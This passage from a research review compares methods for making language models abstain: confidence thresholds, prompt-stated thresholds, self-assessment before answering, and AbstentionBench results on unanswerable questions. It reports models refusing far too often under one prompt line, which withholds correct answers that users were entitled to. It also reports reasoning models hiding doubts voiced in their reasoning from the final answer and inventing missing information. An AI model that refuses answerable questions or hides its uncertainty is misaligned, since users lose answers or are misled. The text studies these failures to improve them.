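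|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, default reward | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on examples labelled "I don't know", and UCPO adjusts its rewards during training. An outside threshold beat both, even without accuracy training. The result against TruthRL was close. With accuracy training, the outside threshold had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of the reward, but it was slightly worse on average on the two models that weren't built for reasoning.

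The stronger argument for an outside threshold is that an engineer can move it at any time, whereas changing the reward and retraining TruthRL shifted coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. But accuracy training often made the models' own confidence signals less reliable, especially for Llama 3.1. The probe remained more reliable because the researchers refitted it after training, so an engineer who updates a model should also refit the score used to withhold its answers.

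An easier method is to state the threshold in the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on twelve versions of four open models and found that abstention depended on the prompt's wording much more than on the threshold. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

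When told never to abstain, the models answered between 35% and 61% of the questions correctly. If they answer only about 9% of questions, they withhold correct answers to at least a quarter of all questions, even if every answer they give is right.

An outside threshold fixes the first problem, since raising it can never increase coverage. Its performance still depends on the questions used to calibrate it. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be right and adjusted these probabilities with labelled examples. When the required accuracy was 75%, a threshold calibrated on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, did worse on another, PopQA, than giving the model "I abstain" as an answer option. Zhang and colleagues tested on both datasets but did not report calibrating on one and testing on the other. Unfamiliar questions therefore remain a problem for confidence scores too. An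 engineer could use a measure of distance from the calibration questions as a warning that a threshold no longer applies.

A model can also decide whether to answer before generating anything, which avoids producing answers that the system then withholds. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. For a small model on mathematics, the decisions had an F1 score of 0.80, averaged over the two choices. Comparing five finished answers scored 0.78, and untrained scores computed from the question alone reached at most 0.57. An OOD score computed from the prompt is limited to the same information, although the study did not test one.

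However, the standard for a solvable mathematics problem was generous, since only one of five attempts had to be right. A model with a one-in-five chance of being right on each attempt would meet that standard 67% of the time, even though most of its individual answers would be wrong. Fine-tuning the models on bare "solve" or "delegate" labels left them, on average, with only about a third of their original ability in mathematics, while reinforcement learning preserved it.

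### Familiar questions that have no answer

All of these methods assume that a question has an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give if the dog needs 5 milligrams per kilogram. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight. Adding "she weighs 12 kilograms" makes the answer 60 milligrams but hardly changes the topic or style, so a distance score has little basis for flagging the version without the weight.

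Kamath and colleagues found that deciding when to abstain and detecting unanswerable questions are different skills. They applied their calibrator to a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions that closely resemble the answerable ones. It scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the most common response. Training BERT on the unanswerable questions barely improved its refusals on out-of-distribution questions.

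*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out information, depend on opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers made some of them by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. For example, "A shelter has 12 cats and 5 find homes. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" A second language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

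Abstention on unanswerable questions ranged from nearly perfect on one set with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average. Training two models to reason step by step reduced their abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Letting one of them reason longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat or fell.

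The reasoning text often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Sometimes the model invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training which rewards only correct answers may discourage abstention. Saved versions of the model Tülu 3 support this, since abstention fell after that stage of training. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but developers still train models with rewards of this kind.

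When the models did abstain, they were usually right to, so they withheld few correct answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without many more mistaken refusals. This is a much better tradeoff than Moon found, perhaps because the prompt explained what makes a question unanswerable instead of just giving the models the option to abstain.
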